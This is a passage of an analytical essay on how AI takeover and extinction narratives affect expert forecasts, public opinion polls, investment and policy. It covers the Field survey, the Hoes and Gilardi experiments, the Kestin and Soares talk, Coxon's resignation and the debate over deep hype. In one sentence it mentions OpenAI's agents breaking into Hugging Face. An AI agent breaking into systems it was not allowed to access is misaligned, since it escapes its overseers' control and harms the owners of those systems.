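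For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. The respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Field then gave each of them one of four short texts at random and asked about the statements again.

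Participants' beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks were exaggerated. Others saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. This split resembles disagreements about the third and fifth premises of the takeover argument. Yet 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

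Many participants didn't know the ideas behind the argument. About 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 58 per cent said the same of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). In the abstract, 21 per cent is given as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results it is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

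Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This is possible, but worry could also lead people to read about AI safety. Theology students know the arguments for God's existence better than most people and are more likely to believe in God, but that doesn't show that atheists disbelieve because they haven't heard them. Fisher and Severini could cite the correlation as a sign of the circle, since people often learn these concepts from others who are alarmed about AI. The correlation is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

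The reading experiment tests the influence of stories more directly. The texts were an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the danger of misaligned AI, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast *Situational Awareness*. A *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk served as a comparison. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect. One participant complained that a text offered only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

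This is limited evidence against the idea that one vivid story easily changes an expert's mind. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, so the survey can't measure the effect of growing up with science fiction and then working for years among people who expect superintelligence.

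Some scholars think vivid stories distort the discussion. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020, from fields including computing, literature and sociology. One said the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made superintelligence very easy to talk about, but didn't make it the greatest risk. Others wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as managing supply chains or caring for the elderly, which seldom attract attention because they are less spectacular.

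The interviews show how these scholars believe stories work, but Chubb and colleagues didn't measure whether any story changed anyone's forecast. They also chose people who study the future of AI and asked them directly about dominant narratives, which encouraged the interviewees to treat narratives as important.

Almost all the interviewees considered superintelligence a subject for fiction. One dismissed warnings about jobs and human survival as "absolute nonsense", because AI systems were inflexible and could do only narrow tasks. That was true of most systems in 2020, but it did not predict the next six years well. A researcher who is tired of hearing about the Terminator may become too confident that nothing like it could happen.

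### Whether forecasters expect to live to see it

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that several colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers expected this to become possible around their seventieth birthdays. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just within their own lifetimes.

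In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest of them from the 1950s. They estimated each forecaster's life expectancy and compared it with the predicted date. If the law were true, many predictions should have fallen shortly before the forecaster's expected death, but they found no such pattern.

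Another pattern did appear: more than a third of the forecasters predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were writing. This range seems to reflect convenience more than fear of death, since it is near enough to make the subject urgent but too far away for anyone to check the prediction soon. The experts' predictions also resembled those of non-experts and those of earlier forecasters whose predicted dates had already passed.

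Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute and Sotala at Yudkowsky's, so people within the community had raised doubts about experts' predicted dates two years before Bostrom relied on them. The predictions they collected were mostly public statements, which bold forecasters are more likely to make than cautious ones. The collection is therefore weak evidence about researchers who give a date only when surveyed. Those researchers have also stopped predicting that AI is a constant number of years away. They gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years in the 2016 survey, and within 18 years at the end of 2024.

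### Whether the forecasts are too early

Experts have mostly predicted progress on recent benchmarks later than it happened. If stories inflated their expectations, they should tend to predict it too soon. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

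Mathematics may provide an example. In 2025 the institute's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians accept the result and it meets the terms of the forecast, the event will have come 14 years before the deadline. One early success doesn't refute the forecast, which allowed for any date up to 2040, but a long run of them would be hard to explain if stories had made the experts too optimistic.

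Forecasts of benchmark scores and of superintelligence could err in opposite directions. Researchers probably estimate benchmark scores from recent results and their own experience, since benchmarks are not the subject of famous stories. For superintelligence, they have much less data and a century of stories. A researcher could therefore be too cautious about next year's test scores and too confident about machines that can do every job, especially if high scores turn out to help little with the work people need done.

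Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, so the forecasters who know the takeover story best have overestimated progress, while the median expert has underestimated it. This fits the idea that stories make people expect too much too soon, but one team's scenario is a small sample, and the team has since moved its dates earlier.

Forecasts of human extinction have no track record to check. Researchers can learn within a year or two that they underestimated AI progress on a benchmark, but as long as humanity survives, neither a 10 per cent nor a 50 per cent estimate of extinction will be refuted.

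## How the stories influence public expectations

Most people have never read Good, Vinge or Bostrom, but many have seen *The Terminator*, and news reports now regularly carry warnings from researchers and executives. Pollsters have recorded in some detail what people expect from AI, but it is much harder to find out how much the stories caused those expectations.

### What people expect

Americans are more worried about AI than hopeful. The non-partisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected a positive one. Most of the rest expected equally good and bad effects. Sixty-three per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 per cent too slowly. In June, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary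 of AI* (2026), 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, up from 64 per cent two years earlier.

People can give these answers without believing in a Singularity. Someone who has watched a chatbot do half her work in a minute has a good reason to expect fewer jobs, even if films about AI have not influenced her.

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public. A 2025 Pew report compared the views of about 1,000 people who work on AI or study it with those of more than 5,000 members of the public. Of the experts, 76 per cent expected AI to benefit them personally and 15 per cent expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24 per cent expected benefit, 43 per cent expected harm and a third weren't sure. For the economy, 69 per cent of experts and 21 per cent of the public expected a positive effect.

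Yam pointed out that the experts earn their living from AI, and people who thought it harmful might have left the field. Experts also tend to know the takeover story much better than the public does, so if knowing it were enough to make people pessimistic about AI in general, the experts should have been more pessimistic than the public.

Pew's questions don't cover when people expect machines to match or surpass them. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) put this question to 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024. While 83 per cent expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, most rejected the idea that machines would either match or surpass people.

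| When Swedes expected it | AI does all types of jobs as well as people | Superintelligent machines beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 13% | 10% |
| In 11 to 20 years | 10% | 14% |
| In more than 20 years | 5% | 11% |
| Never | 72% | 66% |

More people expected superintelligence to escape control than expected AI to match humans at every job. This may seem surprising, because most accounts of superintelligence treat human-level AI as an earlier step, but the two answers are compatible. A machine could be smarter than everyone and still be unable to do physical work such as plumbing. People may also find a familiar story easier to believe than a dry statement about jobs. The wording probably matters too, because the question about jobs resembles the one about occupations, for which AI researchers gave such late dates.

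Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted the Swedish respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. In one group, 42 per cent of the sample, about two-thirds expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and slightly more expected mass unemployment and a serious decline of democracy. In the largest group, 47 per cent of the sample, only about one in nine expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and few expected the other two harms. For many Swedes, then, expecting uncontrollable superintelligence seems to be part of a general pessimism about AI rather than a separate conclusion about machines and their goals. Only a quarter of the people invited took part. The questionnaire also offered no "don't know" option, so some answers may be guesses.

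### Agreement and worry

The number of Americans who seem to fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. When a question names the danger, most people say it is real. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled in October 2025 said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

In September 2026 another firm, Public First, asked 2,064 adults about the same danger for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) is the sum of these three groups, but a person who sees a moderate risk doesn't necessarily fear it.

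Far fewer people choose extinction when they are given a list of worries. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* describes a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov ran for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64 per cent, followed by losing the ability to think for oneself, at 56 per cent. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27 per cent. Any poll Anthropic publishes should be read with caution because the company sells AI, but its own leaders warn about rogue AI, so it had no obvious reason to want that fear ranked last.

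Within about two months, YouGov found that half of Americans considered AI likely to destroy humanity and that about a quarter feared a rogue AI. Wording may explain part of the gap, because people could also destroy humanity by misusing an obedient AI. But people asked how likely extinction is will usually give an answer, even if they have never worried about it.

In one survey, Pew also asked the 57 per cent of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27 per cent of this group, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships. Another 17 per cent, or about one in ten of all adults, mentioned loss of control. This category covers more than fears of an AI takeover. The example Yam read out came from someone who thought governments would be too slow to regulate AI, and it didn't mention machines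 seizing power.

People can have real worries that they don't raise themselves. Only 9 per cent of the same group mentioned job loss, although most Americans say they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs whenever pollsters ask about it. People who write one or two sentences leave out most of what they think, so the open answers are better evidence of which worries come to mind first than of how many people have each one.

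AI as a whole also ranks low among the problems people name without prompting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When pollsters raise the possibility of losing control of AI, however, around 60 per cent of people in several polls say it concerns them.

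SmarterArticles calls it strange that people agree machines may destroy them and then go back to using them. In the October survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But using chatbots doesn't show that the belief is insincere, because one person giving them up doesn't make extinction any less likely, just as one commuter selling her car doesn't stop climate change.

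### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics think the takeover story does harm even if few people worry about it much. Their claim, called the distraction hypothesis, is that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to the harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and lost jobs. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, gave a version of it in Prospect, warning that building regulations "around a future fantasy" would distract from where the real power lies.

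In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose afterwards which ones to report as predictions. The first experiment, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

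Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned the participants in each experiment to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause each of several outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

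The existential headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These increases are small, about 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's range. When the third experiment used a scale from 1 to 10, the rating rose by 0.31, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi needed that correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold three or four of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

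The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms. Most of the results go the other way or show no clear change:

| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
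| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| They would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Of these results, only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the hypothesis. The fall didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger. The margin of error there runs from a fall of roughly 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, so a true fall as large as 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with it. On this evidence, a few alarming headlines don't make people take present harms less seriously.

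People in the third experiment also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. But they thought both would matter about equally if they happened, which suggests that many people didn't literally picture everyone on Earth dying when they answered.

Ratings are probably where distraction is least likely to appear, though, because a person can rate both dangers highly. Newspapers have limited front-page space, and a parliamentary committee that spends the afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. Critics such as Stilgoe are mainly concerned with this kind of attention. The control group also read nothing, whereas a newspaper story about extinction may have replaced one about biased software.

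The evidence on attention and money is weaker, but most of it also counts against the hypothesis. Warnings about extinction filled the news in the spring of 2023, yet afterwards people searched Google for most of the leading advocates and organisations concerned with present harms about as often as before, or more often. Copyright was a possible exception, since searches for it rose over the whole period but tended to be lower when interest in existential risk was higher. General interest in AI was also growing, which makes it difficult to tell how interest in one topic affected interest in another.

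Foundations also kept funding the critics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. Ford also gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, following an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations might have given even more without the talk of extinction, but the field doesn't seem to have been losing its funding to research on extinction risk.

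The clearest sign that talk of existential risk diverts attention from other AI harms comes from government. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already working on bias and misinformation. Such talk could therefore have diverted officials' time even if it never distracted the public. The public may have paid little attention to extinction at all, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through all of the famous warnings.

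### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument might persuade people more than five headlines, which take only a minute or two to read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions at the end.

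About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 per cent to 56.9 per cent, and they became more confident in their estimates. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

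Fifty-four of the 89 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. How far they moved depended on how much they already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

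Kestin and Soares emphasise that newcomers moved the most on average. But there were few newcomers, so they made up only about 10 of the 29 people who moved up. People with moderate familiarity account for more than half of the total increase. The fall among experts comes from two people who changed their minds.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already around 50 per cent when they arrived. The median AI researcher gave 5 per cent in the 2023 survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question. No one knows whether the same talk would persuade a random sample of Americans. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced.

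Without a control group, Kestin and Soares can't tell how much of the change came from the argument and how much from the occasion. People who have just listened to a polite and worried speaker may feel they ought to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. A control audience could have heard an equally good talk by a sceptic, or answered the questions twice with no talk in between. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but somebody with no stake in the result should repeat the experiment and question the audience again some months later. The AI researchers who read a short text in Field's experiment hardly changed their views, so a change of six points may depend on who is listening and for how long.

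### Which warnings people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which warnings about AI would get people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages from a set of 18, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. The messages covered six themes. Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

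They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They also think that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* make a takeover easy to imagine but make it look like entertainment. These causes would help to explain why many people agree that AI could destroy humanity but few make it a priority, although the message test didn't examine any of them.

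The test supports a narrower conclusion than their claim that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", because it only ranks messages against one another. A ranking doesn't measure how many people each message persuades, so the weakest of the six might still persuade many. Each theme also had only three messages, and one poor message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. People who say a message would make them write to their representative may also never write, since saying so is much easier.

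Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI, and all four write as people already alarmed about extinction. They had reason to hope that warnings of extinction would work, so the low ranking is somewhat more believable. But they also favour a campaign built on everyday worries, and the result suits that campaign. If it succeeded, concern about jobs and children would draw attention to existential risk instead of competing with it, which would reverse the distraction hypothesis.

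### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The takeover story reached its largest audience so far in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and explained why on X. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

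The science writer Philip Ball pointed out in Prospect that none of this was new. Bostrom had published the argument in 2014, and Yudkowsky and Soares had published a more alarming version only a year before. Hubinger's figure was also broadly in line with earlier ones. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of about 16 per cent and a median of 5 per cent, though that question set no time limit. But this time the charge that AI companies are reckless came from someone who had worked inside two of them, rather than from a philosopher, and Coxon gave up his job to make it.

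Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly asked what qualified Coxon and Hubinger to make such claims. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks reporters believe industry insiders whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and either ignore critics or label them sceptics. Ball adds that both kinds of insider advertise the technology's power.

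António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the world couldn't afford to ignore concerns about AI, especially when they came from people at the front line of its development, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report. Insiders see models before release, and they know things that outsiders can't, such as which safety tests a company skipped and what their colleagues say in private.

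An insider's testimony is more reliable on some claims than on others. Coxon is a good witness on whether his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone and whether his employers were careful, but he has much less of an advantage in estimating the probability of extinction. That probability also depends on whether governments would step in, whether other machines would resist and how fast factories could build robots. A researcher who trains language models has no special knowledge of these subjects, so Bender's call for many kinds of expertise is strongest here. The insiders in news coverage are also an unrepresentative group, because an employee who thinks the danger is small has no reason to resign over it.

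The suspicion that such warnings are advertising fits Coxon badly, since he accused both companies of irresponsibility and asked nobody to buy anything. Interia reports that some commentators still suspected marketing, despite his denial. Ball is right that reporters should have asked harder questions, but their failure to do so doesn't make the claim they reported false.

It isn't clear whether the episode changed public opinion. Politico's poll began five days after the resignation, and nobody had asked the same question just before it. The nearest comparison is YouGov's survey from the previous October, in which 53 per cent thought that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Politico's figure was higher, at 63 per cent, but it included people who saw only a moderate risk. The poll also came straight after an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for slower development,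 so any rise might have had more than one cause.

People's views on what to do about the danger also depended on the question. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue it. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

### Decades of films and news

None of these studies can measure how growing up with stories about dangerous machines affects people. Karel Čapek's play about robots that wipe out humanity dates from 1920, *2001: A Space Odyssey* from 1968 and *The Terminator* from 1984. The control group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read no headlines, but its members had lived among these stories all their lives. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who already knew such stories.

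The long-term effect could be larger or smaller than these experiments suggest. A lifetime of exposure to these stories could matter a great deal if each one has a small, lasting effect, but it might not matter much if the effect wears off by the next morning or if the tenth story adds nothing to the first nine. Hoes and Gilardi questioned each person only once, so their results fit all of these possibilities.

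Yam was struck by how many people mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001* in their written answers to Pew. She thinks films had prepared the public to fear AI as they never did for smartphones. This is plausible, but people who fear AI for other reasons might also mention a famous film because it is the quickest way to explain their fear. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked which technology first came to mind when people thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction. These answers don't settle whether films made people afraid either, since someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still expect it to end up like the machines in the films.

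In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The famous films were decades old by then, so they can't explain the jump by themselves. ChatGPT and the wave of warnings about extinction both arrived between late 2022 and mid-2023, so the polls can't separate their effects. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots the most, concern kept climbing and reached 55 per cent in 2026. That looks more like a response to using AI, or to a poor market for first jobs, than to a story that every age group has heard.

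Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, did change public opinion, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, real incidents should affect opinion about AI more than another film would. Pew finished its June 2026 survey two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When Pew next asks the same question, the answers will show whether concern has risen since then, but not how much of any rise is due to the agents and how much to Coxon.

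## How the stories influence investment and policy

Belief in superintelligence might change whether it arrives, because investors who believe in it can pay for the chips and ministers who believe in it can write rules for it. A performative expectation is a statement about the future that changes what people do now and so affects whether that future comes about. A forecast that a company will run out of money may be performative because its lenders react to forecasts, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather. Land's hyperstitions are performative expectations that came true.

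### How a promise becomes a target

Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises about a technology turn into requirements in roughly three steps.

First, a promise attracts money and talent. Brown and Michael (2003) point out in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before anyone has shown that the technology is useful, because investors then have no sales to go by. Joly adds in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise has to be legitimate, meaning that it addresses an urgent problem, and credible, meaning that respected specialists support it. In the 1980s, promoters of genetically modified crops said that the crops would end world hunger. They also had to persuade people that ordinary plant breeding had nothing more to offer.

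The promise then becomes a target, as happened with Moore's law. It began in 1965 as an observation about chips, and manufacturers later planned their products around it. A firm that fell behind schedule could expect its chips to be worse than its rivals', so the firms together kept the law true for decades. Joly notes that calling such a pattern a "law" suggests that it is inescapable, although people made it.

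Companies may invest in AGI even when they doubt it will arrive soon, because staying out looks more expensive. Suppose a company thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that AGI will arrive within a decade. Joining the race would cost $20 billion, and missing AGI would cost $300 billion in lost business. The expected loss from staying out is $30 billion, which is more than the cost of joining, so the company invests. Outsiders may then mistake the investment for a sign of confidence and join too.

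The race for AGI fits this account fairly well. OpenAI raised money to build AGI, and in 2020 its researchers published "scaling laws" describing how language models improve as they get larger. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) thinks that these laws and the success of ChatGPT made the promise of AGI more believable. AGI also became a business target, and he cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Governments then began to fear falling behind, and in 2025 President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres.

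An early lead can also lock a technology in. As more people use it, it gets cheaper, people get better at using it, and other products come to depend on it. Alternatives that got no early funding may never catch up. Joly thinks this happened to ecological farming research when funders favoured genetically modified crops.

But a promise can change only what people try, not what is possible. One of Van Lente's examples was the worldwide race for high-definition television, in which European governments and firms spent years on an analogue standard. They abandoned it in 1993, when digital television was overtaking it. Viewers eventually got sharper pictures, but not from the system Europe had backed. Investors in AGI could likewise be right about where AI is going but wrong that language models will get it there.

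### Fictional expectations and deep hype

The sociologist Jens Beckert gave a more general account of such promises in *Imagined Futures* (2016). He argued that when people can't calculate the odds of an economic decision, they act on "fictional expectations", imagined futures that they treat as if they were going to happen. A couple opening a restaurant, for example, need some picture of its success, such as a full room on a Friday night, to sign the lease. Beckert calls such a picture fictional because it is imagined, and it may still turn out to be accurate.

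Building on Beckert, Belsunces Gonçalves defines deep hype as long-term overpromising about a transformation of civilisation, set so far in an uncertain future that hardly anyone can check it now. Ordinary hype is usually brief, because the product soon appears and either works or doesn't. His evidence is a collection of public statements, including OpenAI's mission statement, Altman's blog posts, Andreessen's manifesto, Goertzel's *Cosmist Manifesto* and an interview with Demis Hassabis.

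He sorts the uncertainties that keep the hype going into nine kinds. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it would do, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Vagueness about any of them can make it easier to raise money. If nobody agrees on what AGI is, it is hard to show that a company has failed to build it, and an investor who wants new medicines and one who wants cheaper call centres can both invest in the same project.

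He also explains why venture capitalists, who fund young and risky companies, like such promises. They expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest. If a fund invests equally in twenty companies and nineteen go bankrupt, it still gets back five times its money when the last one returns a hundredfold. Such a fund has good reason to prefer a company with a small chance of enormous success to one that is very likely to make something useful.

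The term "deep hype" describes promises with no date well, such as Goertzel's claim in the *Cosmist Manifesto* that humans will spread to the stars. It fits less well when forecasters can score the promise. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and in January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce. Belsunces Gonçalves treats the changing dates as part of the hype. They may be, but a forecaster who never changed a date in response to evidence would be worse.

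His category is also too broad. It includes promises of abundance and warnings of extinction, predictions of near and distant dates, and both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. It is hard to think of a statement about AGI that he would have to count as evidence against deep hype. He groups Yudkowsky and Hinton with the "cyberlibertarians", who reject democratic regulation of technology, although Yudkowsky wants governments to ban AGI altogether.

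### What sales already explain

Belsunces Gonçalves wrote that AGI had no well-defined business model and that the hype around it often led to no tangible progress. AI companies' sales have grown enormously since then, so enthusiastic investors could now be responding to those sales as well as to the promise of AGI.

OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In August 2026, *The Business Times* reported more than $40 billion. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) gave a much higher figure but relied on anonymous sources. The same month Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

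| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Latest annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $300 billion | $6 billion (2024) | 50 |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | More than $20 billion (2025) | Less than 43 |
| September 2026 | $1.4 trillion (sought) | $40 billion to $70 billion | 20 to 35 |

The valuation rose less than fivefold over this period, while revenue rose at least sixfold and perhaps nearly twelvefold, so sales growth can account for the whole rise. A price of 20 to 35 times revenue still depends heavily on expectations, since OpenAI has enormous costs. But investors might expect only that sales will triple again and that the company will find a way to make a profit, without expecting a Singularity.

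Promises explain the earlier investments better. Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. He said the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and by April 2025 investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion. Without sales, they could judge the company only by its promise and Sutskever's reputation, which correspond to Joly's legitimacy and credibility.

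Both the stories and ordinary commercial pressure drive spending on data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent in a year, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware. Some of this spending responds to a shortage of computing capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had planned capacity for tenfold annual growth, but that its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026. A cloud company with customers waiting has a reason to build whether or not its managers believe the stories about superintelligence. A company that fears losing those customers to a rival also has a reason to build, and the Marxist explanation of investment requires only that fear.

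Data centres take years to build, so companies have to guess future demand. In the late 1990s telecoms executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, and the US Commerce Department repeated the figure. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. That is still very fast, but companies had laid cable for a far larger internet, and several went bankrupt. Forecasts for AI could likewise be exaggerated even though current sales are real. If AI sales stalled for a year or two, it would be easier to tell whether customer demand or belief in superintelligence was driving investment. Companies that were responding to customers would cut their spending, while companies that believed they were racing toward superintelligence might not.

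### The chief executives' essays

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that AI companies' stories about the future also give the companies authority. He compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace". Altman's is about a thousand words long and reads like a prophecy. Amodei's is roughly ten times as long and full of qualifications. Yet Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both:

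- **Self-exemption.** The author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous claims. Amodei writes that he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan and the cure of most mental illness.
- **Inevitability.** The author presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences, and reduces decades of disputed research and investment to "deep learning worked".
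- **Qualified acknowledgement.** The author admits a risk and immediately explains why people will overcome it. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then remarks that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- **Implied indispensability.** The author describes a future that people can't reach without companies like his, but hardly mentions his company. Anthropic appears only twice in Amodei's essay.

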